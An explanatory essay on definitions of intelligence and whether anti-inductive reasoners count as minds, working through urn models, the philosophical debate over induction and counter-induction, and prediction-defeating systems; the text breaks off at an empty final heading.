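# Definitions of intelligence and whether anti-inductive agents count as minds

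## Minds, intelligence and anti-induction: the question explained

Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed dozens of definitions of intelligence without agreeing on one. In everyday cases the choice makes little difference, because people who learn quickly also tend to get more of what they want. It matters more for stranger systems such as the anti-inductive reasoner, an agent that thinks an event less likely the more often it has happened. Each sunrise makes such an agent more confident that tomorrow will be dark. Older philosophy calls it counter-inductive because it reverses induction, the expectation that patterns found in past observations will continue. David Hume questioned the justification for induction in 1739.

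Is an agent like that intelligent, and is it even a mind? The same questions arise for a system that nobody can predict because its behaviour changes whenever somebody learns to predict it. The answers depend on which of three families of definitions is used. The goal-achievement definition equates intelligence with the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and the adaptation definition equates it with the ability to adjust to new conditions with limited knowledge and resources. The threat definition, which a commenter offered in a 2013 discussion on the LessWrong forum, counts a system as sufficiently intelligent if it is effective enough in the real world to threaten the speaker's values.

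"Mind" and "intelligence" mean different things, though arguments about anti-induction often switch between them. Intelligence comes in degrees, whereas people usually speak of a thing as either having a mind or not. Ordinary usage also ties having a mind to believing, perceiving and wanting, and often to conscious experience, none of which is part of a measure of performance. So a person can consistently hold that a badly confused creature has a mind but very little intelligence, or that a chess program is superb at its task but has no mind. Writers on artificial intelligence often use "mind" more broadly, for any system that takes in observations and acts on the conclusions it draws from them. An anti-inductive reasoner is a mind by that definition. If a mind must also have some minimum of sanity or competence, whether an anti-inductive reasoner qualifies depends largely on how that minimum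 is defined.

### Agents, priors and simplicity

These arguments use terms from probability theory and computer science, and a fairground game can introduce most of them. A stallholder draws coloured balls from an urn and pays a coin to any visitor who correctly guesses the next colour. The visitor is the agent, a system that receives observations (the colours) and chooses actions (the guesses). The urn and the stallholder make up the environment, the rest of the world, which supplies the observations and receives the actions. The goal is to win coins. These terms describe only roles, so the agent could be a person, a program or a device that always says "red".

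A prior is the set of probabilities a reasoner assigns before seeing any evidence, though it is easy to mistake it for a single number. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Inductive Bias* (2007) compares two reasoners who draw balls from an urn of ten. The first knows that the urn holds 5 red and 5 white balls and that drawn balls are not put back. The second believes that somebody picked a number at random between 0 and 1 and used it as the chance of red for each ball. Before any draws, both assign a probability of 1/2 to each ball being red. After three red balls, the first reasoner lowers the probability that the next is red to 2/7, because only two of the seven remaining balls are red, while the second raises it to 4/5.

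For this reason Yudkowsky, in the follow-up essay *Priors as Mathematical Objects*, treats a prior as a probability for every possible sequence of observations. Ten draws of two colours can come out in 1,024 ways, and a full prior assigns a probability to each. Those probabilities already determine everything the agent will conclude from the draws, and Bayes's rule, the formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, only works out those conclusions. The rule makes an agent's beliefs consistent but doesn't guarantee that they fit the world. In the comments, Yudkowsky compares consistent beliefs to five maps of a city, which can agree with each other and still be wrong about the streets.

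Priors can also assign probabilities to explanations. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 fits the rule 2*k*, which continues with 10. It fits the rule 2*k* + (*k*−1)(*k*−2)(*k*−3)(*k*−4) equally well, but that rule continues with 34. Nearly everyone answers 10 because they consider the simpler rule more probable before looking at the data. A prior that systematically gives simpler explanations higher probability is an Occam prior.

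Theorists make "simpler" exact with Kolmogorov complexity (K), the length of the shortest program that produces an object on a chosen reference machine. A string of a million zeros has a low K because a very short program can print a zero a million times. A record of a million fair coin flips almost certainly has a K of about a million bits, since no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. Switching to another reference machine changes K by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. No algorithm can compute K for every object, so in practice people approximate it. The standard Occam prior gives each hypothesis a weight of 2<sup>−K</sup>, so each extra bit of program length halves the weight. If the longer rule for 2, 4, 6, 8 needs twenty more bits than the shorter one, it starts out about a million times less probable.

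An agent cannot fully reverse this by always favouring the more complicated hypothesis. Only finitely many programs have any given length, so an infinite list of hypotheses must include longer and longer programs. Their probabilities must add up to 1, so they shrink towards zero along the list. An agent can therefore prefer complexity only up to some point, or within a finite set of hypotheses. Anti-induction about repeated events does not have this limit.

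### Three red, six white

Suppose the stallholder has drawn nine balls, 3 red and 6 white. What is the chance that the next one is red?

One visitor thinks that each ball has the same unknown chance of being red, and before the first draw considered every value of that chance equally likely. The correct formula for this visitor is Laplace's rule of succession. After R red and W white balls, the probability that the next ball is red is (R+1)/(R+W+2), which here is 4/11. The visitor expects red to stay the rarer colour because it has been rarer so far. The anti-Laplacian rule swaps the two colours in the numerator and gives (W+1)/(R+W+2), or 7/11. Under this rule, red is more likely to come next because it has been rarer so far.

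Another visitor has no odd rule. She knows that the urn began with 10 red and 10 white balls and that the stallholder keeps every ball he draws. Seven of the remaining eleven are red, so she too says 7/11.

| Balls seen so far | Laplace's rule | Anti-Laplacian rule | Known urn, 10 red and 10 white, balls not put back |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 red | 2/3 | 1/3 | 9/19 |
| 3 red | 4/5 | 1/5 | 7/17 |
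| 3 red, 6 white | 4/11 | 7/11 | 7/11 |
| 9 red | 10/11 | 1/11 | 1/11 |

After exactly nine draws, the last two columns agree whatever colours were drawn, because the number of red balls left, 10 − R, then equals W + 1. After any other number of draws, they can differ. So a single answer of 7/11 does not show whether a visitor reasons perversely or has sensible beliefs about an unusual urn, but a longer record of guesses would.

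For another urn, the anti-Laplacian rule gives exactly the right probability at every step, however long the record. The urn starts with one red and one white ball, and after each draw the stallholder returns the ball and adds a new one of the opposite colour. After R red and W white draws, it therefore holds W + 1 red balls out of R + W + 2, as the rule requires. This is a case of Friedman's urn. In Pólya's urn, the inductive counterpart, the new ball matches the one just drawn, so the count of red balls is R + 1, as in Laplace's rule. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) notes that draws from this Pólya urn follow exactly the same law as independent draws with one unknown chance, chosen uniformly. Real processes can resemble either urn. For example, if a factory's managers tighten the safety rules after each accident and relax them after each quiet month, an accident makes further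 accidents less likely, as in Friedman's urn.

The two urns also differ in the long run, as Alves and Rosales (2025) explain in *Friedman vs. Pólya*. In Pólya's urn, the share of red balls settles at a value determined by chance. In Friedman's urn, it always tends to one half, whatever the urn held at the start. Alves and Rosales prove that if the stallholder usually follows Pólya's recipe and occasionally Friedman's, the share still tends to one half, however rare the Friedman steps are. In their simulations with Friedman steps 5% of the time, it got there very slowly. If the urns are read as models of belief, a visitor who uses Laplace's rule learns the long-run share of red from the draws, while an anti-Laplacian visitor is certain before the first draw that it will be one half.

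*Priors as Mathematical Objects* calculates the probability of the sequence red, white, white, red, red under Laplace's rule by multiplying the successive predictions, 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 2/5 × 1/2 = 1/60. The anti-Laplacian rule gives the same sequence a probability of 1/20, three times as much. For five reds in a row, Laplace's rule gives 1/6 and the anti-Laplacian rule gives 1/720. Both agents are coherent, since each has a proper prior that adds up to 1, but they assign more probability to different kinds of world.

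If the anti-Laplacian rule is just the set of beliefs appropriate to Friedman's urn, an agent that follows it may be making no mistake at a stall that really has such an urn. The problem arises when the agent keeps the rule no matter what comes out. In the comments on *Inductive Bias*, Yudkowsky pointed out that a mixture of several priors is itself a prior, one that can learn which of them fits, though it needs slightly more evidence. Suppose a visitor thinks the urn is equally likely to be Pólya's or Friedman's, and nine red balls come out. The probability of that run is 1/10 with Pólya's urn and about 1 in 3.6 million with Friedman's. The visitor now favours Pólya's urn by 362,880 to 1 and expects another red with a probability very close to 10/11. The pure anti-Laplacian agent, which gave Pólya's urn no probability to begin with, expects another red with a probability of 1/11.

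An "anti-inductive reasoner" is an agent whose prior favors the end of a streak in every domain, from urn draws to sunrises, and gives no probability to the world working otherwise. Expecting one particular streak to end is not enough to qualify. How badly such an agent does depends on which environments it meets, so a definition of intelligence as goal achievement has to specify which environments count and how much weight each one gets.

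### The non-learner and the system that defeats prediction

Two other things often go under the same name or turn up in the same arguments, and neither is an anti-inductive reasoner.

One is the non-learner, an agent whose prior treats all observations as independent, so that no evidence changes its predictions. The usual example is the "binomial monkey prior", which the physicist E. T. Jaynes discusses in a section of *Probability Theory*. A monkey fills an urn with ten balls, choosing each one separately, red with probability 1/4 and white with probability 3/4. Suppose the first three balls drawn are all red. Yudkowsky's *Inductive Bias* describes the long way to calculate the chance that the fourth is red, which is to list every possible content of the urn, update the probability of each on the three reds, and average. The answer is 1/4, the same as before any balls were drawn.

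The agent does learn something, but only about the balls it has already seen. It first expected the urn to contain 2.5 red balls, and now it expects 4.75, including the three already drawn. That leaves an expected 1.75 reds among the other seven balls, which is still 1/4 of them.

Yudkowsky then says that an agent with a maximum-entropy prior, one that spreads its probability as evenly as possible, never learns anything, not even anything false. Readers in the rerun of *Inductive Bias* objected that the monkey's prior is not maximum-entropy, and they were right about the wording. Spreading probability evenly over all 1,024 sequences corresponds to a monkey that picks red half the time. Both monkeys make each pick independently of the others, and this independence prevents learning. The urns of the previous section can also produce this agent. If the stallholder returns each ball and adds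 one of each colour, the urn stays half red and the draws give no information about later ones.

The anti-inductive reasoner adjusts its predictions after every ball, but in a steady world it adjusts them in the wrong direction. Anyone who defines intelligence as adaptation has to say whether this is poor adaptation or no adaptation at all. The non-learner raises a simpler problem because it does not adjust.

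The other is the prediction-defeating system, whose behaviour changes so that predictions about it fail, however it reasons itself. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Markets are Anti-Inductive*, applied the word to financial markets. According to the summary in the rerun of *Markets are Anti-Inductive*, he claims that regularities traders could have exploited in the past should not be exploitable in the future. A reader's comment under the original post illustrates how a pattern disappears because people have noticed it. If everyone expected a ten-dollar share to rise to thirty, nobody would sell it for ten, and it would already be trading near thirty. An essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, read on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2020), uses the word much more broadly, for anything that "fights back against your attempts to understand it".

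This use of the word describes how a system looks from outside, while the anti-Laplacian rule describes how an agent reasons. A system can fit either description without fitting the other. The traders in a market may all be ordinary inductive reasoners, and old price patterns stop being profitable because the traders learn from past prices and act on what they learn. The anti-Laplacian agent, meanwhile, is very easy to predict. Anyone who knows its rule and has kept count of the balls can work out its next guess and, if the urn is nearly all red, can repeatedly win bets against it.

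## Philosophers on beings that reason against experience, 1739 to the 1990s

Hume set out his doubts about induction in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and more briefly in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748). In the later book he asked what reasoning leads people to conclude that the next loaf of bread will feed them because past loaves have. Henderson's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Problem of Induction*, reconstructs Hume's answer as a dilemma. The conclusion about the next loaf relies on a principle of uniformity, which holds that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. An argument for that principle would have to be either demonstrative or, in Hume's term, probable. Demonstrative arguments establish only what nobody can deny without contradiction, and one can suppose without contradiction that the course of nature will change. Probable arguments draw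 on experience and rely on the assumption that the future will resemble the past, so anyone who defends induction by its past success assumes the principle in dispute.

Hume attributed people's trust that bread will nourish them to "custom", a natural instinct that reasoning can neither produce nor prevent, and he didn't want them to give it up. His argument removes the most obvious way of showing that a counter-inductivist, or anti-inductive reasoner, is wrong. But it doesn't favour the counter-inductivist either, who has no proof that the next loaf will be poisonous. Bertrand Russell wrote in 1946 that "there is no intellectual difference between sanity and insanity" unless Hume's problem has a solution.

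Salmon illustrates the difficulty in *The Problem of Induction* with a crystal gazer who is asked whether crystal gazing is a good way to predict things. The gazer looks into his ball and announces that crystal gazing will work very well from now on, while science will have a run of bad luck. He argues that if scientists may use their method to judge itself, he may do the same with his.

### Two arguments that support themselves

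Max Black argued, in essays he collected in 1954, that induction could support itself without circularity. According to *Is Epistemic Circularity Vicious?*, a chapter of Larry Sanger's dissertation, Black considered an argument circular if its conclusion was among its premises, or if nobody could come to know one of its premises without also coming to know the conclusion. Black's argument avoids both because its only premise is a record of how often an inductive rule has worked, which anyone can learn without knowing how the rule will do next time.

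Wesley Salmon replied with a parallel argument for the opposite rule. In *Should We Attempt to Justify Induction?* (1957), he calls the inductive rule R2 and the counter-inductive rule R3. A use of either rule succeeds if it leads from true premises to a true conclusion.

| | Black's argument | Salmon's twin |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | R2: if most A's examined in varied conditions have been B, the next A will probably be B | R3: if most A's examined in varied conditions have not been B, the next A will probably be B |
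| Premise | Most examined uses of R2 have succeeded | Most examined uses of R3 have failed |
| Conclusion | The next use of R2 will probably succeed | The next use of R3 will probably succeed |

If most Italians a traveller has met had dark eyes, a traveller using R2 would predict that the next one will too, and one using R3 would predict light eyes. R3 fails where R2 succeeds, so the same history makes both premises true. Yet when the two rules are next applied to the same case, at least one conclusion must be false.

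Salmon objected to Black's use of the word "evidence". Black's premise supports his conclusion only if past success counts in favour of future success, and that is what R2 was supposed to establish. Someone who thought past success made future failure more likely would take the same record as evidence against R2. Peter Achinstein also charged Black with circularity, in the journal *Analysis* in 1962, and defended the charge there the following year. An argument that uses a rule to conclude that the same rule is reliable is usually called rule-circular, a term that goes back to a distinction Richard Braithwaite drew in 1953.

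Black answered that a self-supporting argument can only strengthen a rule that people have no independent reason to reject, and that they have plenty of reasons to reject R3. In his 1967 encyclopedia article *Induction*, he still maintained that nobody had shown his reasoning to be mistaken, though he conceded that it didn't get to the root of Hume's problem. *The Problem of Induction*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, similarly presumes that a way of reasoning is legitimate until shown otherwise, and rejects counter-induction because it has typically led to false conclusions. That gives inductivists a fair reason to keep reasoning as they do, but a counter-inductivist takes those past failures as a reason to expect success.

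The two arguments are mirror images as long as the record stays as it is in the table. But suppose a machine alternates heads and tails forever, starting with heads. After any odd number of results, heads is ahead, so R2 predicts heads and R3 predicts tails, and the next result is always tails. After an even number, the two sides are level and neither rule applies. After fifty predictions, R3 has been right every time and R2 has never been right.

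Each party now applies their own rule to that rule's record. R2 has always failed with this machine, so the inductivist infers by R2 that it will fail again and expects tails. R3 has always succeeded, so the counter-inductivist infers by R3 that it will now fail and expects heads. The machine shows tails, as the inductivist expected.

The inductivist and the counter-inductivist have both run into a conflict, because each rule gives one prediction when applied to the machine and the opposite prediction when applied to its own record. The inductivist faces this conflict when R2 is doing badly, and going by the record gives the right answer. The counter-inductivist faces it when R3 is doing well, and going by the record gives the wrong answer. A consistent counter-inductivist should therefore drop the rule after a run of successes but has reason to keep it after a run of failures, so the policy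 supports its own use only where it doesn't work. This doesn't refute the counter-inductivist, who never agreed that a good record is a reason to use a rule, but it does break the symmetry between the two positions. The visitor with the anti-Laplacian prior at the fairground escapes the conflict, because that prior covers only the colours of the balls and the visitor never asks how well the rule has been doing.

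Salmon found another asymmetry. Black had said that both methods correct themselves, since both revise their estimates as results come in. Salmon's point applies when the aim is to estimate how often red will turn up in the long run. The standard inductive method uses the frequency observed so far, so if that frequency approaches a limit, the estimates approach the same limit. A simple counter-inductive method uses one minus the observed frequency. If the frequency of red approaches 90%, its estimates approach 10%. They approach the correct value only if the limit is one half, as it is in Friedman's urn.

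This is part of a defence of induction that Hans Reichenbach developed. He argued that induction will work if any method does, without trying to prove that it will work. If a clairvoyant or a counter-inductivist kept making correct predictions, for example, an inductivist could notice this and start relying on them. The argument needs only logic and mathematics, which a counter-inductivist can accept, so it is a stronger objection to R3 than any appeal to R3's record. However, it guarantees nothing about any finite number of draws, and Salmon didn't think that anyone had yet given an adequate justification of induction. Gerhard Schurz has since revived the approach with results from machine learning about a strategy that follows whichever methods have predicted best. Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, questions Schurz's step from justifying that strategy to justifying ordinary induction.

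### Grue, or which pattern to reverse

Salmon also pointed out that Black's version of the counter-inductive method leads to contradictions. The simple version above shows how this can happen. Suppose ten draws gave 6 red balls, 3 white and 1 black. Subtracting each frequency from one gives estimates of 40%, 70% and 90%, which add up to 200%. Halving them brings the total to 100% and makes the estimate for red 20%. But if the visitor has only two words, "red" and "not red", the estimates already add up to 100%, and the estimate for red is 40%. The estimate for red therefore depends on how many names there are for the other colours. The standard method gives 60% for red either way.

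Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) had already shown that induction depends on vocabulary too. Given some future time T, an object is "grue" if it is examined before T and is green, or is not examined before T and is blue. No emerald has to change colour to be grue. Every emerald examined so far is green and, because T hasn't come yet, also grue. Past observations therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first hypothesis predicts that an emerald first examined after T will be green, and the second predicts that it will be blue.

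To an English speaker, a person who predicts blue is reasoning against experience, but in grue terms that person is an ordinary inductivist who has seen only grue emeralds and expects another. The natural objection is that "grue" mentions a time and "green" doesn't. Goodman answered it by introducing "bleen", which applies to things that are examined before T and blue, or not examined before T and green. Somebody who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before T and bleen otherwise, and could make the same objection to English.

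To call a prediction counter-inductive, one must first choose which predicates should stay the same. Nobody can be counter-inductive in every vocabulary at once, because whatever colour the next emerald has, some grue-like word fits both it and all the past emeralds. A being that reasons against experience "about everything" can therefore do so on every subject, but only in some fixed set of terms.

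Goodman's point allows us to redescribe a single counter-inductive prediction as inductive, but not a lifelong habit of making them. Take the agent that expects darkness tomorrow because every day so far has been bright. A word that made this prediction inductive would have to apply to all the bright days of the past and to tomorrow if tomorrow is dark. When tomorrow turns out bright, the agent expects darkness the day after. The old word no longer fits the record, so a new one is needed each day, with a later T. No fixed word works in a steady world, which is a reason to think the label "counter-inductive" describes something real about the agent as well as the describer's language.

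Goodman's own solution was "entrenchment", the idea that people should project words like "green", which they have often used in successful generalisations, rather than words like "grue", which they haven't. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics find this measure crude and worry that science could never confirm anything in new terms. Entrenchment also makes the difference between inductive and counter-inductive reasoning depend on a community's history.

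Goodman held more generally that rules of inference are correct if they codify the inferences people accept. Stephen Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett objected in 1980 that some people accept the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a result becomes more likely the longer it fails to appear. They cited a nineteenth-century logic textbook that taught it as sound. If acceptance after reflection were enough, this small piece of counter-induction would be justified for anyone who shared the textbook author's view.

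### Rationality as a condition of having beliefs

None of this settles whether a counter-inductivist could be a thinking being. P. F. Strawson's *Introduction to Logical Theory* (1952) came close to settling it by definition, holding that to be reasonable about matters of fact is to proportion belief to the evidence, and that doing so is simply reasoning inductively. Salmon objected that "reasonable" can mean either following the accepted rules or using methods suited to one's aims, and Hume's argument is a reason to doubt that these always coincide. A counter-inductivist is certainly unreasonable in the first sense. From the 1970s, several philosophers held that a creature must be largely rational to have beliefs at all. Combined with Strawson's definition, this view could imply that a counter-inductivist has no beliefs.

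In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter can observe which sentences the speaker accepts and when, but cannot work out what the sentences mean without knowing what the speaker believes, or work out what the speaker believes without knowing what the sentences mean. The interpreter therefore has to assume that most of the speaker's beliefs are true and consistent by the interpreter's own standards, an assumption philosophers call the principle of charity. Davidson concluded that if no such interpretation fits a creature, there is no reason to say that it has beliefs. In a later essay, he asked whether some ancient people really believed that the earth was flat. If they knew nothing about the solar system and very little else that is true of the earth, it is hard to say that their belief was about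 the earth.

David Lewis published a paper with the same title in 1974. In his version, the interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Under Lewis's principle of charity, there should be some common inductive method that would lead to roughly our beliefs from our evidence and to roughly Karl's beliefs from his. In 1983 Lewis added a preference for natural properties, so interpreters should credit people with thoughts about green things rather than grue ones.

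Interpreters need the principle of charity here because the same action can fit very different combinations of belief and desire. Suppose a long record of draws suggests that 90% of the balls in an urn are red, and a visitor keeps guessing white. She may be a counter-inductivist who wants coins, or she may reason normally and want to lose. If both colours pay the same, her guesses fit both explanations, but unequal prizes can distinguish them. Suppose a correct guess of red now pays 20 coins and a correct guess of white pays 1. The counter-inductivist, who gives red a chance of 10%, expects 2 coins from guessing red and 0.9 from guessing white, so she switches to red. The visitor who wants to lose stays with white. Frank Ramsey had shown in 1926 how to recover both beliefs and desires from choices between gambles, and Davidson later built on his method. So behaviour can, at least sometimes,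 show that somebody's expectations run against the evidence.

In "True Believers" (1981), Daniel Dennett held that a believer is anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in quantity. An observer who takes this stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. A chess computer counts as a believer when the best way to predict its move is to look for a good one. When the intentional stance fails, the observer can take the design stance and predict the thing's behaviour from how it works.

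Stich thought this required too much rationality. His example, also from 1981, was a boy selling lemonade at 12 cents a glass who takes a quarter and gives 11 cents change. Anyone can see that the boy has made a mistake and wonder what it was. But a perfectly rational boy would have given 13 cents, so Dennett's strategy fails where ordinary psychology has a useful explanation. Dennett replied that in such cases there may be no precise answer to the question of what the boy believed. Stich came to think that people ascribe beliefs by comparing others with themselves. In *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990) he argued that creatures become harder to describe in terms of belief the more they differ from us, and that the point where we give up describing them this way is not a deep boundary of the mind.

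Christopher Cherniak's *Minimal Rationality* (1986) kept rationality as a condition for having beliefs, but made the condition much weaker. No finite creature could meet an ideal standard of logic. Cherniak calculated that a computer checking each line of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton could not test 138 independent beliefs for consistency in 20 billion years. But if a creature's beliefs made no difference to what it inferred or did, calling them beliefs would explain nothing. He proposed that a believer must make some of the sound inferences open to it, remove some of its inconsistencies, and take some of the actions that its beliefs and desires make appropriate.

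### Counter-inductive about everything

A creature that reasons against experience would expect bread to poison it because bread has always fed it. When hungry, it would try stones, which have never fed anything, and each stone that failed to feed it would make it more confident that the next one would. W. V. Quine remarked in 1969 that creatures whose inductions are always wrong tend to die before they can reproduce. That explains why nobody meets such creatures, but it doesn't show that they would lack minds.

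Like everyone else, the creature can do logic and arithmetic, and it needs accurate beliefs about the past, since it could not reverse a pattern it had failed to notice. This common ground helps it with Davidson's test, but probably not enough. Most beliefs about ordinary objects involve expectations, such as that a solid table will resist a push or that a loaf has a back even when nobody is looking at it. A creature that reverses all of these may not have thoughts about tables and loaves. Its speech would be a greater obstacle, because it would expect a word that people have always understood to baffle them next time. It would therefore have no reason to use any word the same way twice, and an interpreter would have no evidence of what its words meant.

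Lewis's condition excludes the creature more directly, because no inductive method could be common to it and us. But he treated his principles as constraints to satisfy as well as possible overall, so failing one does not automatically rule out a mind. In "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980), he also argued that a madman can be in pain even if his pain has none of the usual causes and effects, provided he is in the state that plays the usual role in other people. By the same reasoning, one counter-inductive human might have beliefs because the same brain states work normally in everyone else. This reasoning would not extend to a whole species of such creatures, because the states would not work normally in any of them.

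The obvious way to apply Dennett's test fails at once, because the creature ought to expect bread to feed it and doesn't. An observer could instead assume that it expects the opposite and acts sensibly on that expectation, which would explain why it chooses stones. But the creature also has to pick the stone up. It expects every arm movement that has worked before to fail, so it tries movements that have never worked. The result would look like flailing, and an observer could predict very little of it from beliefs and desires. Perhaps the creature's reflexes and bodily skills are exempt from the rule, but then it is no longer counter-inductive about everything.

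Ramsey observed that people can check the reliability of memory only by using memory, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in defence of rule-circular arguments. An anti-inductive creature that distrusted its memory because its memory had always been accurate would lose the record of the past that its rule requires.

Cherniak's conditions are the easiest to meet. He wrote mainly about deduction, and he judged actions by the agent's own beliefs, so eating stones is appropriate for someone who expects them to be nourishing. The creature passes if it can act at all. Stich would probably say that it is so unlike us that words such as "believes" fit it badly, and that there is no further fact to discover. The case against a mind is therefore much stronger when the reversal extends to the creature's body, memory and words than when it only produces bad predictions about the outside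 world.

### Counter-inductive about one subject

Some people reason against experience on a single subject. Charles Clotfelter and Philip Cook reported in 1993 that when a number won Maryland's daily lottery, the amount people bet on it fell sharply and took several months to recover. The draws are independent, so a recent win makes no difference to a number's chances. Nobody doubts that these players have minds. Davidson can describe their mistake because they are right about tickets, money and what a number is. They also meet Lewis's requirement, because they form their other beliefs by much the same inductive method as everyone else. Dennett's strategy can be used to predict that they will buy tickets and collect their winnings, with one correction for the numbers they choose. The test with unequal prizes would also work on them, but not on the creature that reverses everything, because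 it would expect a stallholder who had always paid winners to refuse.

An agent can easily keep its beliefs about lottery numbers separate from its other beliefs, because so little depends on them. But an agent that grows more confident every morning that the next day will be dark should also expect the cold to set in, the crops to fail and its neighbours to panic. If it draws these conclusions, a mistake about one subject spreads to most of its expectations; otherwise, its beliefs contradict each other. Cherniak's account allows for such contradictions, because human memory is divided into compartments and people often fail to connect what they know in one with what they know in another. Davidson's "Paradoxes of Irrationality" (1982) similarly divides the mind into partly independent parts, each largely rational within itself. Neither philosopher gave a figure for how much a creature can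 get wrong before it stops having beliefs.

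## Systems that defeat prediction, from the 1960s to today

Unlike a counter-inductive creature, which makes its own predictions go wrong, a prediction-defeating system makes other people's predictions go wrong and may have no expectations of its own.

Suppose the stallholder at the fairground stops drawing balls at random. A visitor always guesses the colour that her rule makes more probable, and says "red" when the two are equally probable. The stallholder knows her rule, so he works out her next guess and picks a ball of the other colour.

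| Draw | Chance of red by Laplace's rule | Ball he produces | Chance of red by the anti-Laplacian rule | Ball he produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | white | 1/2 | white |
| 2 | 1/3 | red | 2/3 | white |
| 3 | 1/2 | white | 3/4 | white |
| 4 | 2/5 | red | 4/5 | white |
| 5 | 1/2 | white | 5/6 | white |

Neither visitor ever wins a coin. Alternating colours defeat Laplace's rule, and an endless run of white defeats the anti-Laplacian rule. So each reasoner can be fooled at every step, but the anti-inductive one fails in the steadiest world possible. A visitor who also looked for alternation would soon start winning, until the stallholder learned her new rule and changed the pattern.

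### A sequence that negates every forecast

Could she find a rule that always catches up with him in the end? Hilary Putnam proved in 1963 that she can't, at least if a computer could follow her rule. He was criticising Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to find formulas for how strongly any body of evidence supports a hypothesis. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, sets out two conditions that Putnam thought such a method should meet. It should eventually detect every pattern that a computer program can generate, and a program should be able to carry it out. The proof that no method meets both is short:

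1. Suppose that some method does meet both conditions.
2. Before each draw, run the method and look at the probabilities it gives to red and white. They add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or less.
3. Make that colour the next ball, and carry on in the same way forever.
4. A program can follow this recipe, because a program can run the method. The first condition therefore requires the method to detect the resulting pattern.
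5. But the method never gives the next ball a probability above 1/2, however long the record grows. It never detects the pattern, which contradicts the first condition.

Logicians call this a diagonal argument, after Georg Cantor's trick of changing every entry on the diagonal of an infinite table. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster loses one bit for giving the actual outcome a probability of 1/2, two bits for 1/4, and nothing for certainty. On this sequence the method loses at least 1,000 bits in 1,000 draws, which is no better than giving every outcome a probability of 1/2, while a forecaster who knew the rule that generates the sequence would lose none.

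One way to avoid Putnam's argument is to give up the second condition. Ray Solomonoff's prediction method, published in 1964, combines the forecasts of all computable hypotheses. It learns every computable pattern, but no program can carry it out exactly. Putnam's recipe then fails at the fourth step, because no program can work out which forecasts to negate. Programs can approximate the method, but Sterkenburg points out that they have to stop approximating at some point to give an actual forecast. If a program decides when to stop, a program is making the forecasts, so Putnam's argument applies to it.

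The defeating sequence is also hardly more complex than the predictor it defeats. Shane Legg, a computer scientist who later co-founded DeepMind, showed this in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). A program that produces the sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and short instructions to run it and flip each prediction. If the shortest program for the predictor takes 10,000 bits and the instructions take 100, then a 10,100-bit program can produce a sequence that the predictor gets wrong at every step.

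Suppose a predictor can learn every sequence with a Kolmogorov complexity of up to *n* bits. It can't learn the sequence that negates its own forecasts, so that sequence must have a complexity of more than *n*. The sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, so the predictor must have a complexity of roughly *n* or more. Legg concludes that powerful predictors have to be complex, even if they have unlimited time, memory and data. The same holds for agents that choose actions to earn rewards, because they have to predict which actions will be rewarded.

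The theorem concerns predictors that can learn *every* sequence up to some level of complexity. A trivial predictor that always predicts "0" can learn some extremely complex sequences, as long as they contain only zeros after a certain point. Legg also describes a single simple predictor that can learn any sequence whose *n*th symbol takes fewer than 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps to compute. The sequences that only complex predictors can learn are therefore practically impossible to produce. However, that simple predictor would need an impractical amount of time. Real predictors have to answer quickly, and a system that runs a fast predictor and flips its answers is nearly as fast.

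### A lamp that contradicts its forecast

The stallholder has to work out the visitor's guess before he can defeat it. If she announces it first, a very simple machine could take his place. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes such a machine, a box with a red light and a green light. It flashes red when somebody enters the forecast "green", and green when they enter "red". The wiring amounts to a switch connected the wrong way round, and Ismael calls the device "perfectly mundane".

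Unless the lamp breaks down, nobody can enter a correct forecast, not even someone who knows every law of nature and every fact about the wiring. But a bystander who sees which forecast is entered can easily predict the lamp, as long as they keep their prediction to themselves. Dorst makes a similar point in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* about an intelligence outside the universe, whose forecasts could never reach the device. Whether the lamp is predictable therefore depends on who is predicting it and whether their forecast is entered.

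Philosophers disagree about what such devices imply for determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Ismael argues that nobody inside a deterministic universe could have all the information needed to predict everything in it, while *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) denies that the puzzle has any bearing on determinism. For the question about minds, it is enough that the lamp could exist. It has no memory or goals and cannot learn, but it defeats a forecaster who knows everything. If defeating revealed predictions were a sign of intelligence, we would have to call a reversed switch intelligent.

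A system can also react to a forecast without defeating it. Herbert Simon showed in the 1950s that a pollster can sometimes publish a correct election forecast even though voters respond to it. Suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and loses half a point for every point the forecast puts her above 50%. If the pollster published a forecast of 60%, she would lose five points and the forecast would be wrong, but if the pollster published 56.7%, she would lose about 3.3 points and the forecast would be correct.

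But if her supporters relax as soon as anyone forecasts a win, there may be no such figure. Suppose any forecast of victory lowers her share from 60% to 45%, and any other forecast leaves it at 60%. Every published forecast is then wrong, because she loses if she is forecast to win and wins otherwise. The lamp works like this second electorate, because it has no state between red and green where the forecast and the result could match.

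### The agent who refuses to be predictable

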